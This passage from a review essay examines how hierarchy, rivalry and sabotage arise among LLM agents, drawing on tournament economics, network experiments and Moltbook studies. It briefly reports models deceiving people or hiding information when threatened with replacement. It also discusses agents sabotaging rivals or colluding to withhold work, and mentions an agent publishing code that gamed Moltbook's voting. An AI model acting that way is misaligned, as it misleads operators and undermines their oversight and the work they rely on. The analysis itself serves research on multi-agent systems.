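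Tournaments are also no longer equivalent to piece rates. An agent that earns 1 per unit of its own output gains nothing by reducing someone else's, so a piece rate would still give a surplus of 1/2, six times what the best tournament now achieves. If sabotage cost ten times as much (10s²), however, the best k would be about 0.9 and the surplus about 0.43, not far from the ideal, so the case against rank pay is strong only where agents can easily sabotage one another's work.

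With three or more contestants, a saboteur has to choose whom to target. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that the target is usually the ablest rival, because if an agent expects one rival to beat all the others, only sabotaging that rival can improve its own chances. Talented contestants may respond by staying out of the contest, and in contests with several rounds they may hold back early on to avoid becoming a target. An operator who wanted to find the best agent could end up discouraging it.

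### Sabotage among people

There is little field evidence on sabotage because saboteurs hide what they do. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) studied it in a laboratory experiment with 336 students in groups of four. One student, the principal, chose the total wage and the gap between the one winning prize and the two losing ones. The other three each chose an effort from 0 to 100 and a level of sabotage from 0 to 50, which reduced each rival's output by that amount. Both effort and sabotage cost money. The computer added a random number between −60 and 60 to each output, and each group played 30 rounds.

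| Change per unit of prize gap | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.292 | 0.110 |
| Sabotage | 0.083 | 0.041 |
| Output | 0.125 | 0.030 |

Both effort and sabotage rose with the prize gap, as Lazear predicted, but by less than half the predicted amount. Sabotage came closer to the prediction than effort did, and since each point of it hurt two people, a wider gap added very little to output. With no prize gap, a purely selfish player would neither work nor sabotage, but in the main version of the experiment the students averaged 24.9 points of effort and 5.7 of sabotage. Average output was 13.6 under fixed wages and 16.0 under tournaments, a small gain given the extra effort.

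The experiment's wording affected sabotage. The main version used neutral language, with students choosing "numbers A and B". When Harbring and Irlenbusch instead described an employer and employees and used the word "sabotage", average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. Letting all four players exchange messages had a larger effect. Sabotage fell to 4.4 and output rose from 15.4 to 34.7, largely because groups agreed on high fixed wages in return for hard work. In the last round, when there was no future cooperation left to protect, communication no longer affected effort or sabotage.

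Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that people chose sabotage less often when they faced the same opponent repeatedly than when opponents changed. But performance was lower in fixed pairs, because the weaker player tended to put in less effort.

One experiment in Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey is hard to explain with a theory that leaves out any taste for status. Charness and colleagues paid people a fixed wage for a task, so nobody could earn more by coming first. Participants still worked harder when told how they ranked, and some paid to damage others' results when they could. Material reward therefore can't fully explain rivalry, at least among people.

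Contests in which rivals judge one another are especially relevant to agents, because operators often have models grade other models' work. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, studied ten years of data from Threadless, a website where members submit designs and rate each other's, with 38 million ratings by 75,000 people. Members sometimes rated in weeks when they had no entry, which provided a baseline for how they rated with nothing at stake. When they were competing, less skilled members pushed up the ratings of their own entries. As members became more skilled, they shifted to marking down their closest rivals, while staying lenient towards people who didn't threaten them.

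Riedl and colleagues also point out a limit on sabotage that is missing from the two-agent model. Marking down the favourite helps every other contestant as much as the saboteur, but any effort or risk falls on the saboteur alone. This should make sabotage less attractive in a large field. It was still visible on a site this size, perhaps because giving a low rating takes little effort and carries little risk.

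### Fighting over a fixed prize

In a tournament, effort at least produces something. Often it doesn't. Suppose ten agents want an extra computing budget worth 100, and each spends resources on messages to whoever allocates it. In the contest named after the economist Gordon Tullock, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If agent i spends xᵢ and the others together spend X, its expected payoff is

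100 xᵢ/(xᵢ + X) − xᵢ

Each agent gains by spending more until 100X/(xᵢ + X)² = 1, where xᵢ is its own spending and X is the total spent by the other nine. When all ten spend the same amount x, X is 9x, and the condition becomes 900x/(100x²) = 1, so x = 9. Together they spend 90 competing for a prize of 100.

Economists call this rent dissipation, the share of a prize's value that competitors use up fighting for it. With N agents the share is (N − 1)/N, so two agents waste half the prize and a hundred waste 99% of it. The winner of the ten-agent contest finishes 91 ahead and looks like a very successful rent extractor, but the other nine each finish 9 behind, so the group keeps 10. The calculation is the same if the allocator divides the budget in proportion to spending instead of giving it all to one agent.

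An allocator can make this worse by responding more strongly to differences in spending. Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021), in *From Monopoly to Competition*, use a more general version in which an agent's chance depends on its spending raised to a power τ, so a higher τ makes small differences in spending matter more. As τ grows without limit, the biggest spender is certain to win, and the contestants' total spending equals the value of the prize on average. Deng and colleagues show that a designer who wants as much effort as possible should choose the contest that leaves contestants with the least, even when other designers are competing to attract them. This makes sense for a sales contest, where the designer wants the effort, but it would be a bad way to hand out a computing budget.

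Whether dissipation is waste therefore depends on whether the effort does anything useful. When it doesn't, some of the earlier conclusions reverse. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that sabotage may then be beneficial, because the fear of it discourages people from lobbying.

Charging more for each successive message reduces the waste from lobbying in Tullock's contest. If an agent's total cost rises with the square of the number of messages it sends, the ten agents together use up 45 instead of 90. Doubling a fixed price per message doesn't reduce the waste, because the agents buy half as many messages and still spend 9 each.

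But even this fails when agents compete by proving how good they are. In Frankel and Kartik (2026), *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, candidates know their own ability and take costly actions to demonstrate it, and the prize goes to whoever seems ablest. Agents might, for example, add ever more tests and documentation to impress a reviewer. If the actions become harder, candidates do less of them, but in the paper's main model they waste the same share of what they stand to gain. A candidate has to spend enough to deter slightly weaker ones from imitating it, and that amount doesn't depend on how hard the actions are. Frankel and Kartik find that the waste falls with fewer competitors or more prizes, or when abler candidates have a larger cost advantage.

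### How many ranks to create

The models so far treat rank as a means to something else. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, ask how a designer should set up ranks if agents value them directly. Each agent knows its own ability, and effort is easier for abler agents. The designer sorts the agents into classes by how much effort they make. An agent's status is the number of agents in classes below it minus the number in classes above. If four agents are in four separate classes, their statuses are 3, 1, −1 and −3. If one agent is placed above three others who share a class, it has a status of 3 and they have −1 each. Status always adds up to zero, so the designer can't increase the total but can distribute it so that agents work harder.

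If the four agents' abilities are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives a total expected effort of 4 with four classes, 3.2 with two classes of two, and 2.4 with one agent above the other three. More generally, a separate class for every agent produces the most effort when high ability isn't too rare. Under that condition, splitting a class encourages the agents who might reach its upper half more than it discourages those who fall into the lower half.

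When high ability is rare enough, the best arrangement has a single winner and puts everyone else in one class. The many mediocre agents all have a reasonable chance of winning, and the occasional brilliant one needs a big reward because it has so little competition. The top class always contains exactly one agent in the best overall arrangement. Moldovanu and colleagues add that where a separate class for each agent is best, a well-chosen pair of classes still produces at least half as much effort. A designer who finds fine rankings difficult to run can probably do without them.

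*Status classification by lottery contests* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for Tullock contests, in which luck plays a part. In these contests, higher classes should contain more agents than lower ones. For example, suppose three identical agents compete, and a lottery fills the places from the top, with chances in proportion to effort. Each agent's effort is 2/3 when there is one place above two, and 5/6 when there are two above one. The difference in status between the classes is 3 in both cases, but with two top places, an agent that misses the first can still win the second, so its effort counts in two draws instead of one.

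The best hierarchy depends on whether ability or luck decides rank. A test that exactly measures clearly different models is closer to Moldovanu and colleagues' contest, where a single leader is best. An erratic judge ranking copies of one model is more like the lottery, where it may be better to single out whoever comes last. Money can change both results. The lottery result can fail if agents also receive money, and when status comes only from money, Moldovanu and colleagues find that one winner above everybody else is best. Both results assume that agents care about their class, which still has to be shown for LLM agents.

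### From employees to agents

Ordinary engineering choices already introduce relative rewards into agent systems, though an operator may not think of these rewards as pay. A leaderboard that decides which agent gets the next job is a tournament. Top-k selection, in which an operator runs many agents and keeps the best k, is a tournament with several prizes. A shared budget becomes a Tullock contest if agents can increase their share by asking for more.

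Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, make the general case for applying this kind of economics to agents. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, that knows things the principal doesn't and may want something different. The agent can hide what it does after taking the job (moral hazard) or what it is like beforehand (adverse selection). The agency loss is the gap between what the principal wanted and what it gets.

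In their illustration, a mine owner can't see whether a miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one in three to two in three. Without a find, the mine yields $500. On a fixed wage the miner shirks and the owner expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for a find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

A supervising model is often in the mine owner's position. Rauba and colleagues argue that it can't read its helpers' internal computations, may never see their reasoning, and can't fit everything they have read into its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. If it could easily check all of this, there would be little point in delegating. This part of their argument is convincing. They also argue that helpers may have goals of their own, citing tests in which models deceived people or hid information,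 often when threatened with replacement. Rivalry over rank doesn't require such goals, because the operator's scoring rule is enough to set the helpers against each other.

Rauba and colleagues also consider the objection that LLMs may not be rational actors, and reply that developers train LLM agents to optimise objective functions, so the assumption of a reward-maximiser may suit them better than it suits people. But a model may have maximised a score during training, and that doesn't mean it will pursue any reward it is offered in use. An agent whose prompt promises the winner a bonus receives nothing it can spend, and may act as if the bonus mattered or ignore it. Selection could still produce rivalry. If an operator keeps copying the instructions and memories of the agents that come first, and some of them came first because they withheld help, the habit will spread whether or not any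 agent wanted to win.

The theory's assumption about effort is harder to apply to LLM agents. People dislike effort, so a bigger prize gap draws more of it out of them. An LLM agent doesn't get tired, and its operator pays for the computing, but it usually has a limited number of steps. Suppose such an agent cares only about winning. It will divide its steps between its own work and sabotage so that one more step on either would help its rank equally. A bigger prize gap raises the value of both kinds of step in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the split. Lazear's remedy of narrowing the gap would then do nothing until the gap reached zero. If training has made the agent reluctant to harm others, it will weigh that reluctance against the prize, and the size of the gap matters again. Experiments that vary only the size of the prize could distinguish these cases.

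Lazear and Rosen also assumed that contestants don't communicate or collude. Agents in a shared environment usually can communicate, and copies of one model may reach the same decision even without doing so. In the two-agent tournament, if both agents did no work, each would still win half the time and would avoid the cost of effort. Each agent's expected payoff would rise from 1/2 to 1, while the operator would still be paying but would get no work.

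## The view that ranks form by accumulation without any agent seeking them

Suppose two copies of the same model work as coding helpers, and other agents choose which one to ask. Neither copy has a title or is rewarded for answering more questions. Each has answered one question so far. The other agents favor experience, so a helper's chance of getting the next question equals its share of the questions already answered.

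If two helpers have each answered one question, and the other agents choose between them in proportion to how many each has answered, the first choice is a coin toss. The helper chosen has then answered two out of three, so it gets the next question with probability 2/3, and if it does, the one after that with probability 3/4. By the time the two have answered 100 questions between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, and about a fifth of the time one helper has answered at least 90. If the other agents had tossed a coin every time, both helpers would almost always have answered between 35 and 65.

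Network scientists call this preferential attachment, the tendency of those who already have many connections to attract more. With ten identical helpers, the same rule gives the busiest one an average of 29% of the questions in the long run and the least busy one 1%, for an average Gini coefficient of 0.45. The order is also stable, because after several hundred questions, one more hardly changes a helper's share. The helpers therefore form a hierarchy, although none of them gave up anything to lead it. The leader's position is due to chance, and a different helper would probably lead in a rerun.

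The result depends on how strongly a helper's popularity attracts new questions. Researchers often assume that a helper's chance of getting the next question is proportional to xᵝ, where x is the number it has already answered. If β is 0, past answers don't matter, and if β is 1, we get the example above. If β is above 1, one helper eventually gets practically every new question. If β is between 0 and 1, early leads fade and a fixed group of helpers drifts back towards equal shares.

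### Whether models follow popularity

Several experiments suggest that language models prefer to connect with agents who are already popular. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024), agents joined a growing network one at a time, and each read about the existing agents' links before choosing whom to connect with. They favoured well-connected agents more than a null model would predict, though GPT-3.5 did so less than more capable models. *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) reports a stronger tendency in Gemini 1.5 Flash, although link counts were the only information the model had. Its networks looked more like the result of always picking the most connected candidate than of picking candidates with probability proportional to their links.

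*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment in which agents could also judge the options for themselves. It adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended any it liked. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents did this without seeing anyone else's choices. Another 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents saw a running count of recommendations, and in half of these worlds the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

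Without the counts, random halves of the group ranked the songs almost identically. When agents saw the counts, the hits differed between worlds, even with the same songs and the same model. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when the list order was random and for all 13 when popular songs came first.

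Songs can't seek rank, so this is a clean demonstration that ranks can form by accumulation alone. More capable models were less susceptible. Hashemi and colleagues also found that the LLM populations strayed about nine times as far from independent judgement as the people in Music Lab when the list was in random order, and about four times as far when popular songs came first. The human comparison is rough, because people listened to music while the models read lyrics. GPT-5 came close to the human figure when popular songs came first. Unlike a song, an agent that others ignore could try to change that.

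### Elites in teams of identical agents

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, looked for accumulation in the work agents do together. They ran teams of 8 to 512 agents, doubling the size at each step, on about 400 tasks in coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. All agents in a team ran the same model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiment, with the same base prompt and tools. The teams used seven communication layouts: a chain, a star, a tree, a hierarchy, a fully connected network, a sparse mesh and a network that routed messages by reputation. About 98,000 runs produced more than 1.5 million coordination events.

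The events concern claims, which may be proposed solutions, criticisms or intermediate results. An agent can revise a claim, contradict it, merge several claims into one or delegate part of the task. The events that follow from one original claim form a cascade. Most cascades stayed small, but the largest contained 1,320 events.

To measure the elite, Venkatesh and Cui ranked agents by the number of claims each produced and calculated the top tenth's share of all claims. If all agents contributed equally, this share would be 10%.

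| Agents in team | Top tenth's share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 0.20 |
| 32 | 21% | 0.25 |
| 128 | 23% | 0.31 |
| 512 | 29% | 0.39 |

Equal shares are too easy a baseline, though, because chance alone makes shares unequal. If 512 agents made an average of two claims each, and each claim came from a randomly chosen agent, the Gini would be about 0.39 and the top tenth would have about 24% of the claims. With an average of ten claims each, the Gini would be only 0.18. So if agents in bigger teams each made fewer claims, some of the rise in the table would happen without any elite.

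As evidence for a mechanism, Venkatesh and Cui estimated an attachment strength, β, from how much more often agents built on claims that already had a lot of activity. The correlation between β and the top tenth's share was 0.97 across conditions and equally high across the four models they compared. GPT-4o-mini had the highest β (0.16) and the largest share for the top tenth (25%), while Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest of both (0.07 and 14%). They conclude that agents whose claims attract attention early remain central as others keep returning to those claims.

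The correlation is striking, but the attachment is weak. At a β of 0.16, a claim with ten times as much activity as another is only about 1.4 times as likely to attract the next step, compared with ten times as likely in the example of the two helpers. Very large cascades can also occur without any attachment, when agents pick claims at random. If each claim prompts about one more on average, most cascades end quickly and a few become enormous. Agents may also return to a claim because it is good, and the base prompt told them to build on useful earlier reasoning.

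Some of the concentration came from the layouts. With GPT-4o-mini, the top tenth of agents produced 32% of the claims in the star and the fully connected network, 21% in the hierarchy and 17% in the chain. The star has a hub by design, but every agent in the fully connected network could reach every other, so the inequality there is harder to explain and is probably the better evidence for accumulation.

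### Why merging lags behind branching

Delegating a subtask or contradicting a claim creates new claims for other agents to take up, so branching leads to more branching. A merge turns several claims into one, which leaves other agents less to respond to. It also requires one agent to take in several lines of reasoning at once, and each agent in these experiments could consider only 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of text. According to Venkatesh and Cui's fitted growth rates, the largest cascade in a team of 512 is about 34 times the size of the largest in a team of 8, but the largest merge combines only about six times as many claims.

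The number of merges per branching step fell from 0.21 in the short cascades of small teams to 0.07 in the largest cascades of 512-agent teams. Of the runs with the most intense coordination, 68% failed, compared with about 52% of all GPT-4o-mini runs. The failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones. But hard tasks probably cause both long disputes and failure, so this comparison can't show that a lack of merging caused the failures.

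Venkatesh and Cui therefore tried adding merges, using a method they call Deficit-Triggered Integration. A monitor follows each cascade and calculates

deficit = a tᵇ − M

where t is the number of events since the monitor last stepped in, M is the number of merges, and a and b come from ordinary runs. The first term estimates how much unresolved disagreement a cascade of that length usually contains. When the deficit exceeds a threshold, the agents stop branching and a model combines the latest claim from each live branch into one. Everyone working on the cascade receives the result and continues from there. The threshold is one standard deviation above the average deficit at which ordinary cascades ended.

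The method produced relative gains in task success of between 2.07% (question answering in a chain) and 12.34% (planning in densely connected networks). GPT-4o-mini solved about 45% of planning tasks overall, so 12% more would be five or six percentage points. The gains were largest where merging had lagged most, which is good evidence that large teams merge too little. The top agents' share of the work also fell, but the method didn't limit any agent's influence directly, so we can't tell whether this helped.

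### When stronger or weaker models become central

When all the agents in a team are identical, it hardly matters which one ranks highest. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) mixed two types of agent to see which would become central. The agents either answered questions for which each held only one of five pieces of evidence, or debated questions with several defensible answers. The paper describes a testbed of 100 agents, but by default a run starts with four agents and adds one more in about half of its 100 steps.

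At each step, a program pairs up some agents. One agent in each pair writes a paragraph to persuade the other to work with it. The other decides whether to accept and how many tokens and rounds and how much reasoning effort to spend on the exchange. Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured a type's influence by dividing the communication it sent by the communication it received.

| What differed between the types | Usually more influential | Usually less influential |
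|---|---|---|
| Size or version of the model | GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Developer of the model | GPT, Gemini, Grok | Llama, Qwen, Mistral |
| Role, with the same model | Explainer, Comprehensive Analyst, Proponent | Verifier, Selective Analyst, Opponent |
| Role, with a weaker model in the favoured role | Explainer, Comprehensive Analyst, Proponent | Verifier, Selective Analyst, Opponent |

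Stronger models thus became central when the types differed only in their model. When the types had different roles, the role mattered more, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could dominate the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the sociologists' term for invisible barriers that keep qualified people out of top positions. They also use the term when one of two equally capable types dominates the other.

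Part of the accumulation is built into the protocol. The program that proposes partners picks type R with probability

(D_R + 1.5 N_R) / (D + 1.5 N)

where N_R is the number of type-R agents, D_R is the communication they have received, and N and D are the totals for everyone. (A similar rule, based on communication sent, decides who makes the approach.) After 100 steps, D is 300 and N is about 54. If type R has half the agents but 70% of the communication, it therefore makes up about 66% of the candidates. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge this, and justify it on the grounds that no agent in a large network can see everyone. But it means that the experiment assumes that prominent types get more exposure, rather than discovering it.

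The rule treats both types alike, so the reason Explainers usually ranked above Verifiers must lie in the agents' messages and decisions. The prompts gave each agent its partner's role and model, and instructed it to judge reliability by how persuasive, representative and confident the pitch was. Explainers and Proponents can probably write a confident pitch more easily than Verifiers and Opponents. Verifiers also have to receive and check other agents' claims, so their low ratio of sent to received communication may partly reflect a division of labour.

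This accumulation differs from that in the example of the two helpers, where one became the leader by luck. Here, a small but consistent preference for one type grows as that type gets more exposure. Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that if the process has a single stable equilibrium, each type's share of communication settles there regardless of early events. The same type should then win every time, whereas Hashemi and colleagues' song rankings differed in each world.

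Zhang and Krishnamurthy tested whether the resulting networks affected accuracy by freezing them and letting the agents exchange information for five rounds on each of 50 questions. Correct answers became more common when the central agents were the reliable ones. When they weren't, hallucinations (invented claims) became more common, and *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) explains that the group then loses the stronger agents' contributions and amplifies the weaker agents' errors.

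Zhang and Krishnamurthy then weakened the central type's advantage by subtracting a constant from all the communication it sent to the other type. As they increased the constant, accuracy rose modestly where the central type was less reliable and gradually fell where it was more reliable. The quality of debate answers followed the same pattern. They conclude that designers should strengthen attachment when reliable agents lead and weaken it when they don't. However, their adjustment can only weaken attachment, so the advice to strengthen it is an extrapolation. All agents in the accuracy tests ran Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the tests compare more and less reliable roles, not stronger and weaker models.

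### Attention on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026 for AI agents to post, comment and vote while people watched, though how much of the content agents produced on their own is disputed. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna et al., 2026) covers its first 12 days, when 15,083 accounts were active. The Gini coefficient was 0.601 for posts written but 0.992 for upvotes received, with the top 1% of accounts getting 97% of the upvotes. Without that 1%, the Gini for upvotes was still 0.786. When one account had commented on another's posts, the second had commented on the first's posts in only about 1% of cases. This figure is a lower bound, because the data include at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments.

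The gap between 0.601 and 0.992 overstates how much more unequal attention was than contribution. The Gini for writing comments was 0.926, and for posts and comments together it was 0.861. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) gives a similar figure of 0.839 for activity. Upvotes are also a doubtful measure of attention. One post had 886,840 upvotes, about 59 times the number of active accounts. Active agents' attention could not explain this total, but silent accounts, repeated voting or a fault in the counter could. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) reconstructed the network of replies and found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions, which is far less unequal than the distribution of upvotes.

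Accounts that joined early received far more upvotes. The first quarter to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each and the last quarter 1.9, with medians of 21 and 1. Accumulation would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Late arrivals had less time to collect votes, the platform may have promoted some early accounts, and more skilled operators may have joined first. Price and colleagues therefore call the pattern consistent with preferential attachment but do not claim that preferential attachment caused it.

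Later data give some reason to doubt this view. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.901 for upvotes and 0.966 for karma, the platform's reputation score. But karma barely correlated with an account's activity (r = 0.05), and the account with the most karma had written four posts. The paper concludes that the top accounts had not earned their karma by participating. Upvotes on individual posts fit accumulation better. They barely correlated with a post's length (r = 0.06) but correlated more strongly with its number of comments (r = 0.32). This would happen if early votes made a post more visible and visibility brought both comments and votes. However, length is a poor measure of quality, and good posts would also attract more comments and upvotes.

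Hou and Ji compared Moltbook with a null model that shuffled who replied to whom while keeping each agent's number of incoming and outgoing links. The real network had fewer mutual ties and more sharply separated communities than the shuffled networks. But the shuffling preserves the inequality of attention, so the comparison can't show whether that inequality exceeds what chance would produce. Moltbook had a typical number of links compared with human social networks of its size, but its best-connected agents interacted mainly with poorly connected ones, which is unusual among people.

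The one-way pattern lasted beyond the launch. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, compared 17.7 million Moltbook comments from January to July 2026 with Reddit comments from an equally long period in 2008, soon after Reddit let users create their own communities. Agents on Moltbook still mostly broadcast, while people on early Reddit replied to one another more.

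This pattern of accumulation doesn't seem inherent to LLM agents. In *Experimental evidence on the emergent social network patterns of LLM-driven multi-agent system*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated agents memories, teams and relationships that carried over from round to round. Their agents formed more mutual ties than a shuffled baseline would predict, and were more likely to connect if they had contacts in common. By contrast, half of the accounts in Price and colleagues' data were active for less than two and a half minutes, which leaves little time to return a comment. An agent that remembers who helped it can build a relationship, while one that visits briefly and reads the most visible post will mostly add to that post's lead.

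### Unequal attention is not yet competition

Accumulation can explain why identical agents end up with different ranks even when rank brings no reward, and why the leader may be no better than the rest. It is also compatible with the view that models learned status behaviour from human text, since a preference for popular agents could be learned even if the hierarchy it produces is unintended. Price and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from their training data to defer to popular accounts, and that public vote counts then let them do so at machine speed.

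Accumulation alone does not explain rivalry. The busier of the two helpers did nothing to get ahead and has no reason to defend its lead, and the other has no reason to resent it, so sabotage, flattery and hoarding would not be expected. But if attention brings something scarce, such as the next job or a larger computing budget, accumulation determines which agent starts ahead, and agents that pursue rewards have a reason to compete for the rest.

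An experimenter could distinguish accumulation from status-seeking by hiding the popularity counts halfway through a run. If the hierarchy exists only because other agents follow whoever is visibly popular, it should start to fade, and the leader should keep working as before. If the leader instead diverted some of its limited steps from the task to winning back its followers, that would be evidence that it was seeking status.

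## The sceptical view of emergent hierarchy

Learned habits, rewards and accumulation are all explanations of how agents produce a hierarchy. Sceptics reply that in many reported cases the hierarchy didn't emerge from the agents' interactions. They point instead to the prompt, the way hierarchy was measured, chance, and the possibility that people were operating the top accounts.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

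Sceptics' strongest evidence comes from Moltbook. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) reports that security researchers examined the forum's unprotected database and found that about 17,000 human accounts operated its claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists found that people could also post directly as any agent. Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents people were steering.

Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at set intervals (at least four hours apart on Moltbook) to read the forum and decide whether to post. A person can also prompt an agent at any time, which disrupts this schedule. Li calculated each account's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. A perfectly regular account scores 0. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.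 Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% in between. The other 82% of accounts had posted too rarely to classify.

Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a lobster religion called Crustafarianism. None started with a clearly autonomous account. One, the agents' habit of writing about "my human", echoed the forum's instructions to agents.

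The percentages are rough because agents can post irregularly without human help. An agent that wakes on schedule and posts with probability p each time has a CoV of √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three-quarters of the time. An outage can have a larger effect. An agent that posted every four hours except for one 48-hour silence would have a CoV of about 1.5 over 20 gaps, if the calculation included the silence, and would count as human-influenced.

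Li checked the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li attributes this to attentive owners reconnecting their agents first. But Li also reports that 47.9% of accounts active in the days after the restart were autonomous, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people returned. These explanations contradict each other, and Li had no accounts of known type to test the method on.

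Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent instructed in this way to collect followers can do so at regular intervals. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) conjectures that no observer can tell from a routine post whether an agent acted on its own, because a private instruction could have produced the same post.

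The evidence about the top of Moltbook's rankings is stronger. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in the initial data, almost all on one day. When several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Figures in *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) show that three of these accounts also wrote three of the forum's four highest-scoring posts, each with more than 580,000 points. Another agent had published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. Some of Moltbook's extreme inequality in upvotes therefore probably came from people running scripts, and that part is weak evidence of whom the agents preferred.

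### Social output without much influence

It is unclear how much the agents that weren't scripted affected one another. Zhang and colleagues describe an "illusion of sociality" on Moltbook. Within days, its agents were writing about governance, trade and religion, but 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and only 4.1% of interacting pairs replied to each other. Nearly half of the forum's communities died within an hour. The quarter of agents that wrote most about identity and consciousness interacted with 38% fewer partners than the next quarter. About one account in seven showed signs of coordinated control, such as duplicate text.

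The contrast with people is smaller than it first appears. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that about 60% of engagement on Reddit also consists of direct replies to posts. Its larger dataset includes Moltbook threads up to 31 levels deep, while the deepest in Zhang and colleagues' data had four. Shallow conversation is also compatible with hierarchy, since a broadcaster can lead an audience without replying to it.

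Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested influence more directly. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved closer in meaning to the high-scoring ones. The results looked almost the same when they shuffled the scores at random. They also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone's post with the 20 it wrote after. Commenting didn't bring the agent's writing any closer to that post than to a random post from the same day.

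To look for lasting leaders, Li and colleagues then ranked each day's agents with PageRank, which gives an agent more weight when prominent agents reply to it. A few agents stood out each day, but which ones changed from day to day. Attention was therefore unequal, but there was no stable hierarchy, at least at the top. They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received a valid recommendation. Since status depends on shared opinion, this is fairly good evidence that there was little status among Moltbook's agents.

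These results cover less than two weeks on a forum that was growing quickly, and an agent can't adapt to scores that its software doesn't show it. Brach and colleagues' review of earlier Moltbook research also cites a finding that agents shifted their content towards what others upvoted. It is therefore too early to say that agents on such platforms don't influence one another.

### The PIMMUR principles

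Laboratory experiments avoid hidden human operators, but their prompts and procedures can still create the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six requirements for simulations that use language models to study human social behaviour. Its September 2026 version applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers.

| Principle | What a study needs | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents with differing backgrounds, roles or personalities | 85.4% |
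| Interaction | Agents that respond to one another, not to figures the researcher made up | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents that carry information from round to round | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts that don't steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents that can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | A comparison with evidence about real people | 36.1% |

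At least 91.1% of the studies failed one or more of the six principles, and only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six. The rest did not report enough information to be judged on every principle.

To test unawareness, the auditors gave each study's prompts to six recent models and asked what the experiment was about. The models were right 65.2% of the time. They recognised public goods and common-pool games especially often, and only 10.5% of studies using those games passed the test. This is a problem for research on rivalry and extraction, which relies heavily on those games. However, a model that can identify an experiment when asked won't necessarily do so while taking part, and many of the original studies used older models.

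The figure for minimal control is also uncertain. The six models that judged the prompts disagreed widely, with one passing 28% of studies and another 73%. They also agreed only moderately with human judges.

The auditors also repeated five experiments with better controls. In one, the original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias when reading fake news. Without that line, the share who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. Another experiment tested whether agents arrange friendships and enmities so that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". The share of groups balanced in this way fell from 61% to 34% once agents had to work out relationships through conversation. With the original prompt, agents had often cited the relevant theory by name in their reasoning.

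The experiment closest to hierarchy gave a similar result when it was repeated. In the original, each new agent saw how many friends the others had and chose whom to befriend. In the repeat, agents chose after talking to one another, without seeing those counts. A few agents still became far better connected than the rest, and the distributions of connections in the two versions were statistically indistinguishable.

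*The PIMMUR Principles* applies its principles to claims about people and explicitly exempts studies of what a group of machines does, so the 91.1% figure is not a failure rate for research on hierarchy among agents. A team of coding agents can have a harmful hierarchy without resembling a human office. But minimal control and unawareness still matter, because they help show whether the agents or the researchers produced the ranks.

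### How an experiment can create its own hierarchy

Five confounds are especially relevant to experiments on rank:

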